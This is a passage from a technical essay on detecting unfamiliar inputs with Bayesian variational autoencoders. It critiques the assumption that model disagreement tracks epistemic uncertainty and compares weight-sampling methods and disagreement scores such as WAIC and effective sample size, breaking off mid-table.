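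The first premise seems the safest. Glazunov and Zarras defend it by pointing out that modern networks have far more parameters than training examples, so several parameter settings could have generated the same data. However, different settings can give the same model. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) analyses networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged. Reordering the units changes the weights but not the output, so a layer of 100 distinct units has about 10¹⁵⁸ equivalent settings. If the network has spare units, one unit can also be replaced by two copies, each with all its weights multiplied by √½. This changes neither the output nor the sum of squared weights, so a standard Gaussian prior does not favour either version.

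Rügamer shows that the posterior over the weights of such a network can stay wide even with unlimited data, while the variance of its output falls to zero. VAEs have a further redundancy, because rotating the code space leaves the standard Gaussian prior unchanged. A decoder that undoes the rotation in its first layer gives every image the same likelihood as before. The argument therefore holds only if many different densities fit the training data, and a large number of weights is not enough to show that they do.

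### The comparison with classifiers

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato support premises 3 and 4 mainly by analogy with classifiers. Classifiers trained to a single best fit tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, while Bayesian classifiers are, according to the paper, much more robust. VAEs consist of the same kind of networks and also keep a single fit, so Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato expect them to be overconfident too, and expect a Bayesian approach to help.

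The analogy is a good reason to distrust a VAE's likelihoods, but a less convincing guide to the remedy. If three classifiers each give a different class a probability of 0.98, averaging their predictions gives each of those classes a probability of about a third, which removes the overconfidence. Averaging likelihoods has no comparable effect, so Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato use disagreement between models instead.

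Classifiers and density models also differ in what the training data imply about unfamiliar inputs. A classifier of animals and vehicles has no correct label for a house number, whereas the correct density for a density model to give it is close to zero. The training data bear on that density because the total probability must be 1, so any probability the model gives to house numbers leaves less for photographs of animals and vehicles.

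This constraint is very weak. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs. If a model gives house numbers no probability, and a millionth of its total probability is then moved to them, the likelihood of each photograph falls by one part in a million. The log-likelihood of the whole training set falls by only 0.05 nats, far too little to rule out the change. Moving only 10⁻⁶⁰ would lower it even less. Yet if both versions spread the moved probability over house numbers in the same way, their likelihoods for any one house number differ by a factor of 10⁵⁴, or about 124 nats. Models that fit the training data about equally well can therefore assign very different likelihoods to house numbers. Whether plausible VAEs actually do so depends on the architecture and the prior, since changing a VAE's density at house numbers requires changing weights that also affect photographs.

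The evidence from classifiers and other predictive networks is disputed. In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) question whether exact Bayesian inference makes a network good at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, even when the model family contains the truth. They argue that the common practice of testing new inference methods on detection benchmarks has created the false impression that it does.

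To avoid errors from approximate inference, they studied infinitely wide networks, which behave like Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, and for regression its posterior has an exact formula. Its kernel sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are related before any data arrive. With the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

k(x,x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

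the relation fades with distance, so each observation reduces uncertainty only nearby. After one noise-free observation at 0, with ℓ = 1, the variance at x is 1 − exp(−x²), which is 0.22 at x = 0.5 and 0.9999 at x = 3. A detector needs exactly this pattern.

The kernels of common architectures do not guarantee that uncertainty rises away from the training inputs. For ReLU networks, the kernel depends on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them, and has no term for the distance. D'Angelo and Henning found that the uncertainty of common architectures did not follow the distribution of the training inputs, and that finite-width networks behaved consistently with infinite-width ones. They conclude that detecting out-of-distribution inputs depends on the prior over functions, which is determined by the architecture and the prior over weights. They also expect a trade-off between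 detection and generalisation. For example, a model that assumes a signal repeats can predict well beyond the observed interval, but for the same reason it will have little uncertainty there.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, likewise call it misleading to claim that epistemic uncertainty increases away from the data while aleatoric uncertainty does not. Depeweg and colleagues' experiments show that epistemic uncertainty is sometimes, but not always, highest where data are scarcest. In a regression problem with 750 points in three clusters, it was highest where the points were sparsest. In a simulation of an agent moving around a square, it was highest in the top right corner, although data were scarcest in the bottom right. The agent returned to the bottom whenever it crossed the top edge, so the motion near the top was harder to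 learn and needed more data.

### What data near zero reveal about ten

A Gaussian example (this and the later Gaussian calculations are the author's own) shows how data can constrain a model far from where they lie. Suppose the data follow N(μ,1) and the posterior for μ after N observations is N(0,1/N). Each plausible value of μ gives the log-likelihood

log p(x|μ) = −½ log 2π − ½(x − μ)²

and the variance of this quantity across the posterior is x²/N + 1/(2N²). With N = 100, the standard deviation is about 0.1 nats at x = 1, a familiar value, and 1.0 at x = 10, which is ten standard deviations from the mean. The models disagree more about the stranger value, as premise 4 predicts.

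With N = 10,000, the standard deviation at x = 10 falls to 0.1. This is still ten times the value at x = 1, so the ranking is unchanged, but a cut-off chosen with 100 observations would now miss the outlier. The disagreement at 10 shrank even though no new observations came from near there. The same parameter sets the density at 0 and at 10, so data near 0 also reduce the disagreement at 10, which makes Premise 3 false for this model.

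D'Angelo and Henning describe a more extreme case, in which only two functions, g and h, are possible, and they differ at every input. Once data from a limited region show that g is correct, no uncertainty remains, even at inputs far from the data.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs the opposite case, in which all the training inputs are at X = 0 and their labels are fair coin flips. The label at X = 1 equals a hidden bit J, which has no effect at X = 0. Even a million training examples give no information about J, so the epistemic uncertainty at X = 1 stays at log 2, about 0.69 nats, while one observation at X = 1 would remove it. Young concludes that "reducible by more data" has no clear meaning until someone specifies where the data come from. This kind of uncertainty would help detection, because adding more data of the familiar kind would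 not reduce it. A VAE lies between these extremes. Its weights affect all images, but some combinations of them may matter only for images outside the training set.

Trained networks may agree even where samples from the exact posterior would disagree. In a noisy version of Young's example, where the label at X = 1 matches J 90% of the time, the true epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats. When Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on it, their disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats late in training. Each network had learned the best single prediction, 50%, whereas samples from the true posterior would have split between 10% and 90%. This happens when the training objective has a unique best predictor, as it does for networks trained across many simulated datasets.

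If many predictors fit perfectly, the starting weights matter instead. For a linear model with more weights than data points, Young proves that the ensemble's variance is proportional to the square of the scale of the random starting weights, and the researcher chooses that scale. Neither result concerns VAEs, but both show that disagreement between trained networks need not measure how much the training data leave undetermined.

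### Agreement at the densest point

The same Gaussian calculation in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, tests premise 4 on an input that is dense but atypical. Let each coordinate have known variance 1 and an unknown mean, with N = 10,000. The variance of the log-likelihood across plausible models is now

‖x‖²/N + 784/(2N²)

A typical sample has ‖x‖² close to 784, so the standard deviation is about 0.28 nats. At the origin, only the second term remains and the standard deviation is about 0.002 nats. The models therefore disagree about 140 times less at the origin than on typical samples, although by premise 4 they should disagree more there, because the origin is atypical despite being the densest point.

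In this model, a detector based on disagreement would make the same mistakes as the density-threshold rule. As ‖x‖² grows, the average log-likelihood falls and the disagreement rises, so both scores rank all inputs in the same order. Suppose the unfamiliar inputs have variance 0.25 per coordinate, like the low-variance values in Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation of the inversion. These inputs have higher likelihoods than familiar ones, and the standard deviation across models is about 0.14 nats, half the value for familiar inputs. The AUROC of either score would be close to 0.

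The near-perfect agreement at the origin depends partly on treating the variance as known. If the models also learn a single variance σ² shared by all coordinates, the posterior for σ² is narrow, with a relative standard deviation of about 0.05%. But the log-likelihood at the origin contains the term −392 log σ², so even this small uncertainty gives the log-likelihood a standard deviation of about 0.20 nats across models. At a typical sample, that standard deviation stays at about 0.28 nats, because the squared-distance term offsets almost all of the effect of a change in σ². If each coordinate has its own unknown variance, the standard deviation remains 0.20 nats at the origin and rises to about 0.40 nats at a typical sample. Under all these assumptions, the models agree more about the origin than about typical samples.

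The plausible models agree at the origin because they have all correctly learned that the density there is high. A better density estimate would not make the origin typical. Parameter uncertainty therefore offers no general protection against atypical inputs in high-density regions. It can flag such an input only if the plausible models happen to differ there for some other reason.

Ten thousand samples determine a Gaussian's few parameters well, and those parameters fix the density everywhere. A VAE might differ because it has many more weights, and its training photographs may do little to constrain the likelihood of a plain grey image. The Gaussian case shows that premise 4 does not always hold, but we can't use it to predict how any particular VAE will behave.

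## Estimating a distribution over the weights of a variational autoencoder

In the Gaussian examples, a formula gives the exact posterior. For a VAE, Bayes' rule involves two intractable integrals, and a Bayesian VAE has to approximate both. The first is over the weights and normalizes p(D|θ)p(θ). The second is over the latent codes and appears in p(D|θ) once for each training image.

### The full variational treatment

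Kingma and Welling trained their 2013 models with a small weight-decay term, which corresponds to a standard Gaussian prior on each weight. The result was still a point estimate, roughly the most probable setting of the weights under that prior. In an appendix, they derived a method for estimating a distribution over the weights, but left experiments with it to future work.

The appendix gives every weight a mean and a standard deviation, which together define a Gaussian distribution q(θ). The identity behind the ELBO then applies a second time, to the whole training set instead of one image:

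log p(D) = F + KL[q(θ) ‖ p(θ|D)]

F = E[log p(D|θ)] − KL[q(θ) ‖ p(θ)], with θ drawn from q(θ)

Since log p(D) does not depend on q, any change to q that raises F also brings q closer to the posterior. F still contains the intractable log-likelihood, so Kingma and Welling put the sum of the images' ELBOs in its place. This makes the bound looser, but it is still a lower bound on log p(D). For one random image x, one code z and one draw of the weights θ, the estimate of the bound is

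N [log p(x|z,θ) + log p(z) − log q(z|x,φ)] + log p(θ) − log q(θ)

where N is the number of training images. The factor N is needed because one image stands in for all of them. The weights take the form θ = μ + σζ, where ζ is standard Gaussian noise, for the same reason as the codes.

With a standard Gaussian prior, the penalty for each weight follows the same formula as the penalty for a coordinate of the code. But each image has its own code, while all images share the weights, so the penalty for a weight enters the bound only once. A weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05 has a penalty of about 2.5 nats. With 60,000 training images, this precision improves the bound if it raises the average ELBO by more than 0.00004 nats. For a million such weights, the total penalty would be about 42 nats per image. A weight that raises the ELBO too little to offset its penalty stays close to the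 prior, so it varies widely between sampled models.

*Least Square Variational Bayesian Autoencoder with Regularization* (2017), which restates the scheme, gives the aim as reducing overfitting and improving generalisation; detection was not the original purpose. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato list a few other attempts at Bayesian inference in generative models, for uses such as continual learning (training on a series of tasks) and active learning. They say none of these addressed unfamiliar inputs.

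### Bayes by Backprop

Blundell and colleagues developed the same idea for predictive networks in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015), under the name Bayes by Backprop. Glazunov and Zarras applied it to the decoder of a VAE and kept a point estimate for the encoder. Each decoder weight has a trainable mean μ and a trainable number ρ that sets the standard deviation through σ = log(1 + e^ρ), which is always positive. Each training step draws a value for every decoder weight, computes the ELBO of a batch of images with the resulting decoder, and adjusts μ, ρ and the encoder to raise the ELBO. After training, each new draw of the weights gives another sampled model, and Glazunov and Zarras used 200 of these.

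Their prior on each weight is a mixture of two Gaussians of different widths. The narrow one pulls most weights towards zero, while the wide one lets a few grow large. The KL divergence from this prior has no closed form, so they estimate it during training from the same draws of the weights. Convergence was very slow with the starting values they tried first, but improved when they drew the starting means from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 and set every ρ to −3, which makes σ about 0.049.

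The printed objective omits Kingma and Welling's factor N. It sums the ELBOs over one batch but doesn't scale down log p(θ) − log q(θ) to match. Taken literally, with batches of 100 images, this would fit the weights as if the training set had only 100 images, and the sampled models would differ from one another far more than samples from the posterior given the full training set. If the code follows the formula, some of the method's success at detection may come from this extra spread.

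Treating the weights as independent has the opposite effect. Suppose two weights each have a posterior standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, because the data determine their difference well and their sum poorly. The independent Gaussian that minimises the KL divergence gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.14. The standard deviation of their sum is then 0.2 instead of 2.0, so the approximation removes most of the variation in the direction that the data constrain least.

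Researchers also disagree about whether the method is practical. In *Laplacian Autoencoders for Learning Stochastic Representations*, Miani, Warburg and colleagues (2022) found it too brittle for fitting autoencoders. They wanted a distribution over the weights of both the encoder and the decoder, whereas Glazunov and Zarras needed one over only the decoder's weights.

### Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

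Sampling methods do not assume that the posterior is Gaussian. Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC), which Chen, Fox and Guestrin introduced in 2014, treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape. The height of the landscape is the potential energy

U(θ) = −Σ log p(x|θ) − log p(θ)

with the sum over all training images. The posterior is proportional to exp(−U), so plausible settings of the weights lie in the valleys. An optimiser would bring the ball to rest at the bottom of one. A sampler keeps it moving, so that in the long run the share of time it spends in a region matches the region's posterior probability.

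The original Hamiltonian method needs the gradient of U over the whole training set at every step. SGHMC estimates it from a random batch B:

∇U ≈ −(|D|/|B|) Σ ∇log p(x|θ) − ∇log p(θ)

where the sum now runs over the batch. With 60,000 images and batches of 100, the factor |D|/|B| is 600. Without it, the prior would count 600 times too heavily.

The random choice of batch makes the gradient noisy, which would push the ball too high up the slopes. SGHMC therefore adds friction, along with noise of a known size to balance it. In simplified form, each step is

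v ← (1 − α)v − η∇U + √(2αη) ε

θ ← θ + v

where v is the momentum, α the friction, η the step size and ε standard Gaussian noise. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato set the friction to 0.05 and the step size to 10⁻³, in a version that adapts the steps to the scale of the gradients. Glazunov and Zarras used the same sampler.

The weights start at random values, so early in a run they are still moving toward a region of low loss and don't yet represent the posterior. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato treated only the first epoch, one pass through the training data, as this burn-in period. They stored the weights once per epoch, starting at the end of the first epoch according to their pseudocode. A run of 100 epochs therefore yields 100 models, the earliest trained on each image only once. A half-trained model differs from later ones even on familiar images, which weakens the contrast between familiar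 and unfamiliar images that a detector needs.

### What changes when the ELBO replaces the log-likelihood

The potential energy contains log p(x|θ), which is intractable for a VAE, so both pairs of researchers used the ELBO instead. The ELBO equals the log-likelihood minus the encoder's error. With the encoder held fixed, SGHMC and Bayes by Backprop therefore both approximate a distribution proportional to

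p(θ|D) · exp(−Σ KL[q(z|x,φ) ‖ p(z|x,θ)])

The extra factor penalises any decoder whose codes the encoder infers poorly, even if the decoder fits the data well. Suppose two decoders are equally probable under the true posterior, but the encoder's average error per image is 0.001 nats larger for one of them. Over 60,000 images, the difference adds up to 60 nats, so with the extra factor that decoder becomes about 10²⁶ times less probable than the other.

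Excluding some of these decoders, such as those that merely rotate the code space, is harmless. But the penalty also applies to decoders that use the codes differently and would give different results for unfamiliar images, so the sampled models probably cover less than the true posterior does. The encoder also keeps changing during the run, which changes the target distribution, so the stored models are not, strictly speaking, samples from any single distribution.

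### One neighbourhood or the whole posterior

Given enough time, an ideal sampler would visit every region in proportion to its probability, but samples taken one epoch apart may cover only a small neighbourhood. With a friction of 0.05, old momentum halves about every 14 steps, so an epoch of 600 steps is close to a random walk wherever the posterior density is flat. Distance in a random walk grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a direction in which the posterior is ten times as wide takes about a hundred times as long to cross.

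The sampler takes longest to explore the widest directions of the distribution, which the training data constrain least. This is a problem for detection because disagreement about unfamiliar images should come from these directions. Separate regions of weights that fit the data well are even harder to reach, since the sampler would have to pass through weights that fit the data badly.

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato call their burn-in and spacing "robust and effective choices", presumably for detection. A detector might work well even if all its samples came from one mode of the posterior. To test how well the samples cover the posterior, one would start several runs from different random weights and check whether they produce the same spread of likelihoods for a given image.

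Bayes by Backprop uses a single Gaussian, which can describe only one neighbourhood of weight space, yet Glazunov and Zarras found that it detected unfamiliar images about as well as SGHMC did. This is indirect evidence that either variation within one neighbourhood was enough for their image pairs, or the SGHMC samples also came from one neighbourhood.

### Stochastic weight averaging and separate training runs

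Stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian (SWAG), which Maddox and colleagues introduced in 2019, makes use of ordinary training. Because each step uses a random batch, the weights keep moving even late in training, and SWAG fits a Gaussian to this movement. If θᵢ is the setting of the weights after epoch i, the mean and covariance over T epochs are

θ̄ = (1/T) Σ θᵢ

Σ̂ = (1/(T − 1)) Σ (θᵢ − θ̄)(θᵢ − θ̄)ᵀ

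For a decoder with a million weights, the full covariance matrix would have 10¹² entries. SWAG instead keeps the deviations recorded over the last K epochs, which describe correlated movement in at most K directions, and adds a separate variance for each weight. Glazunov and Zarras set K to 40.

The spread that SWAG measures depends on the optimiser as well as the data. Near a minimum, doubling the learning rate of stochastic gradient descent roughly doubles the variance of the weights but does not change the posterior. SWAG therefore matches the width of the posterior only under certain training settings. In Glazunov and Zarras's experiments, SWAG was the weakest of the three methods at detection when they scored images by disagreement.

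A simple way to reach separate neighbourhoods is to train several VAEs from different random starting weights. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato used five such models in one of the methods they compared with their own. Such an ensemble is not a sample from the posterior, because each member is a best fit with no spread around it, and all members count equally even if one lies in a broad region of good settings and another in a narrow one. Young's experiments with small predictive networks also showed that independently trained models can agree closely where samples from the exact posterior would not.

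### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation needs only one trained network. It expands the log-posterior to second order around the trained weights θ\*:

log p(θ|D) ≈ log p(θ\*|D) − ½ (θ − θ\*)ᵀ H (θ − θ\*)

H is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the negative log-posterior. The first-order term vanishes because θ\* is a maximum. The formula describes a Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹, so a sharper peak means less uncertainty. For example, if moving one weight by 0.1 lowers the log-posterior by 2 nats, the curvature is 400 and the standard deviation is 0.05.

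Miani and colleagues used this approximation to build the Laplacian autoencoder, which has a distribution over the weights of both its encoder and its decoder. They had found that a VAE trained on MNIST predicted its smallest output variances far from the training data, where the network that outputs the variance had not been trained. They wanted to derive the uncertainty from the weights instead. All the variation in their model's codes and mean reconstructions comes from the weights. The model is not a VAE, because it has no random latent code once the weights are fixed.

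The main obstacle is the size of H, which grows with the square of the number of weights. Keeping only the diagonal reduces storage, but computing it exactly still takes memory that grows with the square of the size of a layer's output. On a graphics card with 11 GB of memory, the exact method ran out of memory for a five-layer convolutional network and colour images of 36 by 36 pixels. Miani and colleagues pass only diagonal terms back from layer to layer, which assumes that the features within a layer are uncorrelated. Time and memory then grow linearly with image size, which let them train on photographs of faces.

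When they applied the approximation after ordinary training, the average of many sampled networks reconstructed images well, but the individual networks did not. The mean negative log-likelihood was 232, against 25.9 for a version that estimates the curvature during training. That version draws a network from the current Gaussian for each batch, moves the mean along the gradient, and updates the precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance) as

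Hₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)Hₜ + curvature from the current batch

Here α is a forgetting rate. Without forgetting, the precision would grow without limit because training passes over the same images many times. Miani and colleagues set α equal to the learning rate. If the batch curvature stays constant, the precision settles at that curvature divided by α. With a learning rate of 0.001, the precision is then 1,000 times the curvature of one batch, however many images the training set contains. As with SWAG, a training setting helps determine how much the sampled models differ.

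On Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST, the variance of the reconstructions across sampled networks gave an AUROC of 0.96, and the variance of the codes gave 0.91. When the approximation was applied after training, the figures were 0.96 and 0.74. Monte Carlo dropout, which samples networks by randomly switching off units, gave only 0.31 and 0.08 on the same test, so whether variance works can depend on how the networks are sampled.

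The Laplacian autoencoder's log-likelihood score reached 0.98, which Miani and colleagues credit to its calibrated uncertainty. But in the same comparison, an ordinary autoencoder with a squared-error score also reached 0.98, with no distribution over its weights. Yong and colleagues also found that a Gaussian output is enough to separate clothing from digits. The log-likelihood result is therefore poor evidence that weight uncertainty helps. The variance results are better evidence, although they come from a pair of image datasets that simpler methods can separate.

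### One encoder or many

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato built two versions of their Bayesian VAE. In the shared-encoder version, an optimiser fits the encoder while SGHMC samples the decoder, which produces one encoder and M decoders. In the paired version, SGHMC samples both networks, which produces M complete VAEs.

They sampled encoders because a single fitted encoder can give confidently wrong codes for unfamiliar images. They admit that a distribution over encoders "might appear odd conceptually". Since p(x|θ) does not depend on the encoder's weights φ, Bayes' rule does not define a posterior for them. With the decoder fixed, they use SGHMC to sample from a distribution proportional to p(φ) exp(Σ ELBO), which favours encoders that closely approximate the true posterior over codes for the training images.

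The choice of encoder would not affect a likelihood estimate that used unlimited codes, provided the encoder gave every relevant code some probability. Any disagreement due to the encoders is therefore estimation error, as in the earlier example with two codes.

This error may still be useful for detection, because it should vary more between encoders on unfamiliar images. In Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato's experiments, the paired version did better when the familiar and unfamiliar collections were very different, and the shared-encoder version did better when they were similar. The paired version's advantage is not evidence that the decoders learned different densities.

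The shared-encoder version keeps the encoder from the end of the run, which was trained alongside the latest decoders. Decoders from earlier epochs may use the codes somewhat differently, so their likelihood estimates could be worse even for familiar images. Bayes by Backprop, as Glazunov and Zarras used it, partly avoids this problem because the encoder trains against a new draw of the decoder at every step.

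Refitting the encoder to each test image would help separate the two sources of disagreement. Mattei and Frellsen proposed this in *Refit Your Encoder When New Data Comes By* (2018), which Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato cite. If the estimates still differed after an accurate refit, the difference would come from the decoders.

### Choosing the prior

The prior matters most for weights that the data barely constrain. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato gave the weights of each network a Gaussian prior with precision λ, and gave λ itself a Gamma(1, 1) prior. After every epoch they drew a new λ. If one λ covers n weights, its distribution given those weights is

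Gamma(1 + n/2, 1 + ½ Σθ²)

For 100,000 weights with a typical size of 0.05, this puts λ within about half a percent of 397, which corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 0.05. The Gamma(1, 1) prior has almost no influence at this scale. The weights set the width of their own prior, which then limits how far the unconstrained weights can move.

None of this shows which densities the decoder is likely to represent before training. D'Angelo and Henning's work on predictive networks suggests that this prior over functions determines whether uncertainty rises away from the data. In *Model Selection for Bayesian Autoencoders*, Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2021) tuned the prior on the weights so that autoencoders with weights drawn from it produced outputs close to the training data, and then sampled the posterior with SGHMC. They compared outputs with data using a form of sliced Wasserstein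 distance, which projects both sets onto lines and measures how far apart the projections are. They report the benefit for small training sets, where the prior has more influence. But the tuning uses only familiar images, so it does not directly encourage plausible models to disagree about unfamiliar ones.

### What the methods cost

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato say that training a Bayesian VAE is "not significantly more expensive" than training an ordinary one. Each SGHMC step needs one batch gradient, as an optimiser's step does, although they acknowledge that the sampler may need more steps to produce diverse models. Glazunov and Zarras instead measured how long each method took to reach the same likelihoods as an ordinary VAE, and found SGHMC much slower. The two findings are compatible because SGHMC can need more steps even if each step takes about as much computation as an optimiser's.

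| Method | Training time compared with one ordinary VAE | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop | Up to 5 times as long | A mean and a spread for each weight |
| SGHMC | Much longer, but less than Bayes by Backprop | M full sets of weights |
| SWAG | Almost the same | Average weights, a variance for each weight and K deviations |
| M independently trained VAEs | M times as long, if trained in turn | M full sets of weights |

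Glazunov and Zarras point out that even Bayes by Backprop takes less computation than separate training once an ensemble has more than five members. For 200 models, it takes the equivalent of about five training runs instead of 200.

These savings don't apply when the detector is in use. Every sampled model must estimate the likelihood of every test image, and each estimate requires many codes. With 200 models and 100 codes per estimate, scoring one image takes 20,000 decoder passes, compared with 100 for a single VAE.

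## Measuring how much the sampled models disagree about an input

A Bayesian VAE with M sampled models gives each test image M log-likelihoods, which a detector has to combine into one score. Five scores can be used: the average likelihood, the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), the effective sample size, the entropy of the normalised likelihoods, and the standard deviation of the log-likelihoods. The average likelihood and WAIC depend on how high the log-likelihoods are, while the other three depend only on the differences between models.

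Take five models and two images, with these invented log-likelihoods in nats:

- Familiar image: −230.0, −230.2, −229.9, −230.1, −230.3
- Unfamiliar image: −205, −212, −198, −220, −209

Every model gives the unfamiliar image a higher likelihood than the familiar one, so a threshold on any single model's likelihood would fail to flag it. But the models' log-likelihoods differ by up to 22 nats on the unfamiliar image and by only 0.4 on the familiar one. Each log-likelihood is estimated from a limited number of latent codes, so even five identical models would show some spread. Repeating the estimate several times with one model would show how much of the spread is noise.

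### Averaging the likelihoods

The usual Bayesian way to combine the models is to average their likelihoods:

p(x|D) ≈ (1/M) Σ p(x|θₘ)

The logarithm of this average is −230.1 for the familiar image and −199.6 for the unfamiliar one, so the ranking is still wrong. The third model gives the unfamiliar image a likelihood about 1,100 times what any other model gives it. That one model supplies 99.9% of the average, so the result would still be −199.6 if the other four had given the image a likelihood of zero.

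Averaging over more models would not help much. The log of the average likelihood is at most log M below the highest of the M models' log-likelihoods. That is 1.6 nats for five models and 5.3 for two hundred, whereas Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow model gave house numbers a log-likelihood about 2,300 nats per image higher than CIFAR-10 photographs.

Averaging the log-likelihoods would stop one model from dominating, but it would still wrongly rank the unfamiliar image above the familiar one. Their means are −208.8 and −230.1 nats, a difference of 21.3 nats.

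### Subtracting the variance

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, start from the mean log-likelihood and subtract a penalty for disagreement:

WAIC(x) = E_θ[log p(x|θ)] − Var_θ[log p(x|θ)]

Five independently trained models stand in for posterior samples. WAIC's variance penalty lowers the score of any image whose likelihood depends heavily on which model evaluates it. The variance is 0.025 for the familiar image and 66.7 for the unfamiliar one, which gives WAIC values of −230.1 and −275.5. A lower value indicates a less familiar image, so the two are now ranked correctly.

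WAIC ranks the two images correctly only because the variance is large enough to cancel the unfamiliar image's 21.3-nat advantage in mean log-likelihood. If the unfamiliar image's five log-likelihoods kept the same mean but were a third as far from it, their variance would fall to 7.4 and WAIC would rise to −216.2, above the familiar image's score. The models would still disagree about 17 times as much on the unfamiliar image, measured by standard deviation, but WAIC would rank it as the more normal of the two. With this gap in the means, the unfamiliar image's standard deviation must be at least 4.6 nats for WAIC to rank the images correctly.

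Glazunov and Zarras attribute WAIC's poor results in their experiments to this dependence on the mean. Log-likelihoods can vary more from one image to the next than from one model to the next, and the variation between images then determines the ranking. They expect the problem to be worse for models trained on more complex images, whose likelihoods vary more.

WAIC also depends on the unit of measurement, because it subtracts a quantity in squared nats from one in nats. Dividing every log-likelihood by 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, divides the mean by 784 but the variance by 784². The penalty almost disappears, and the unfamiliar image, even with its original spread, scores higher than the familiar one (−0.266 against −0.293). WAIC therefore has to use total log-likelihoods in nats, not the per-dimension figures common in papers on image models.

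Glazunov and Zarras print the formula with likelihoods in place of log-likelihoods. For the unfamiliar image here, the mean likelihood is about 10⁻⁸⁷ and the variance about 10⁻¹⁷³, so the printed formula would give almost exactly the mean likelihood. They report different results for the two scores, so their code presumably used log-likelihoods.

In statistics, WAIC estimates how well a model will predict new data from the same source. According to *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013), WAIC starts from the log of the average likelihood of each data point and corrects for overfitting, for example with the posterior variance of that point's log-likelihood. Choi and colleagues instead start from the average of the log-likelihoods and note that the correction is asymptotically the same. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015)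 cites Watanabe's proof that WAIC approaches the result of leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests a model on each data point after fitting it to all the others.

A short calculation shows where the variance comes from. Multiply the posterior by p(x|θ)ᵗ and renormalise it. Setting t = 1 adds a copy of x to the training data, and t = −1 removes one. Near t = 0, the mean log-likelihood of x changes at a rate equal to its variance across the models:

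d/dt E_t[log p(x|θ)] = Var_t[log p(x|θ)]

Removing x from the training set therefore lowers its mean log-likelihood by roughly the variance. For a training image, WAIC approximates the mean log-likelihood that the image would have had if the models had never seen it. But a test image was not in the training set, so the models have not overfitted to it and there is nothing to correct. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato add that the theory assumes a fixed data distribution, and an out-of-distribution input violates that assumption. The theory therefore does not justify using WAIC as a detector. The remaining argument for it is the intuition that an input is suspicious if its likelihood is sensitive to the choice of model.

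That intuition does not settle the size of the penalty. *Bayesian Analysis for Social Science Research* (2023) uses another standard version:

2 (log E_θ[p(x|θ)] − E_θ[log p(x|θ)])

The two penalties are nearly equal when the sampled models agree, but for the unfamiliar image this one is 18.4 instead of 66.7. Subtracting it from the mean log-likelihood gives −227.2, which is higher than the familiar image's score, so this version would fail even if the spread were not reduced.

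Choi and colleagues also tested whether WAIC could detect atypical points with high density. They fitted ensembles of ten Gaussians to samples from a standard Gaussian and found that WAIC fell steadily with distance from the centre, so the origin had the best score, as it would in the 784-dimensional Gaussian discussed earlier. They concluded that WAIC should not work as a test of typicality, and called its success on their image benchmarks surprising.

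### Scores that use only the differences between models

The effective sample size and the entropy both start by dividing each model's likelihood by the total:

wₘ = p(x|θₘ) / Σⱼ p(x|θⱼ)

The weights for the familiar image are 0.219, 0.179, 0.242, 0.198 and 0.162. For the unfamiliar image, the third model has a weight of 0.999 and the other four share the rest. Likelihoods of colour images can be too small for a computer to represent, so software should subtract the largest log-likelihood from each log-likelihood before exponentiating. This leaves the weights unchanged.

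Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato's score is the effective sample size:

ESS(x) = 1 / Σ wₘ²

The "disagreement score" equals M, the number of sampled models, when all the models give the image the same likelihood, and approaches 1 when one model gives it a much higher likelihood than the others do. The familiar image scores 4.90 and the unfamiliar one 1.00. The name is misleading because a high score means that the models agree, so a detector based on it flags images with low scores.

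Martino and Elvira (2026), in *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures*, explain the formula intuitively. If we repeatedly draw pairs of models at random, choosing each model with probability equal to its weight, the effective sample size is the expected number of pairs needed until both models in a pair are the same. With five equally weighted models, this takes five pairs on average. If one model has nearly all the weight, the first pair almost always matches.

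Glazunov and Zarras proposed the entropy of the weights:

H(x) = −Σ wₘ log wₘ

The entropy runs from 0, when one model has all the weight, to log M, when all the weights are equal. With five models the maximum is 1.61. A low value again means disagreement. The familiar image has an entropy of 1.60 and the unfamiliar one 0.01. The exponential of the entropy, or perplexity, is another way to count models. It is 4.95 for the familiar image and 1.01 for the unfamiliar one.

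Martino and Elvira show that both counts belong to one family, (Σ wₘ^β)^(1/(1−β)). β = 2 gives the effective sample size, the limit β → 1 gives the perplexity, and the limit β → ∞ gives 1 divided by the largest weight. As β grows, the result depends more on the model with the largest weight.

Glazunov and Zarras also proposed the standard deviation, which skips the normalisation and works on the log-likelihoods directly:

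SD(x) = √[ Σ (log p(x|θₘ) − mean)² / (M − 1) ]

It is 0.16 for the familiar image and 8.17 for the unfamiliar one. Unlike with the other four scores, a high value marks an image as strange. Glazunov and Zarras introduced the entropy and the standard deviation after seeing which existing scores worked best in their experiments, so those experiments are not an independent test of the two new scores.

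| Score | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image | Unfamiliar image, a third of the spread | Flag when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of average likelihood | −230.1 | −199.6 | −206.7 | Low |
| WAIC | −230.1 | −275.5 | −216.2 | Low |
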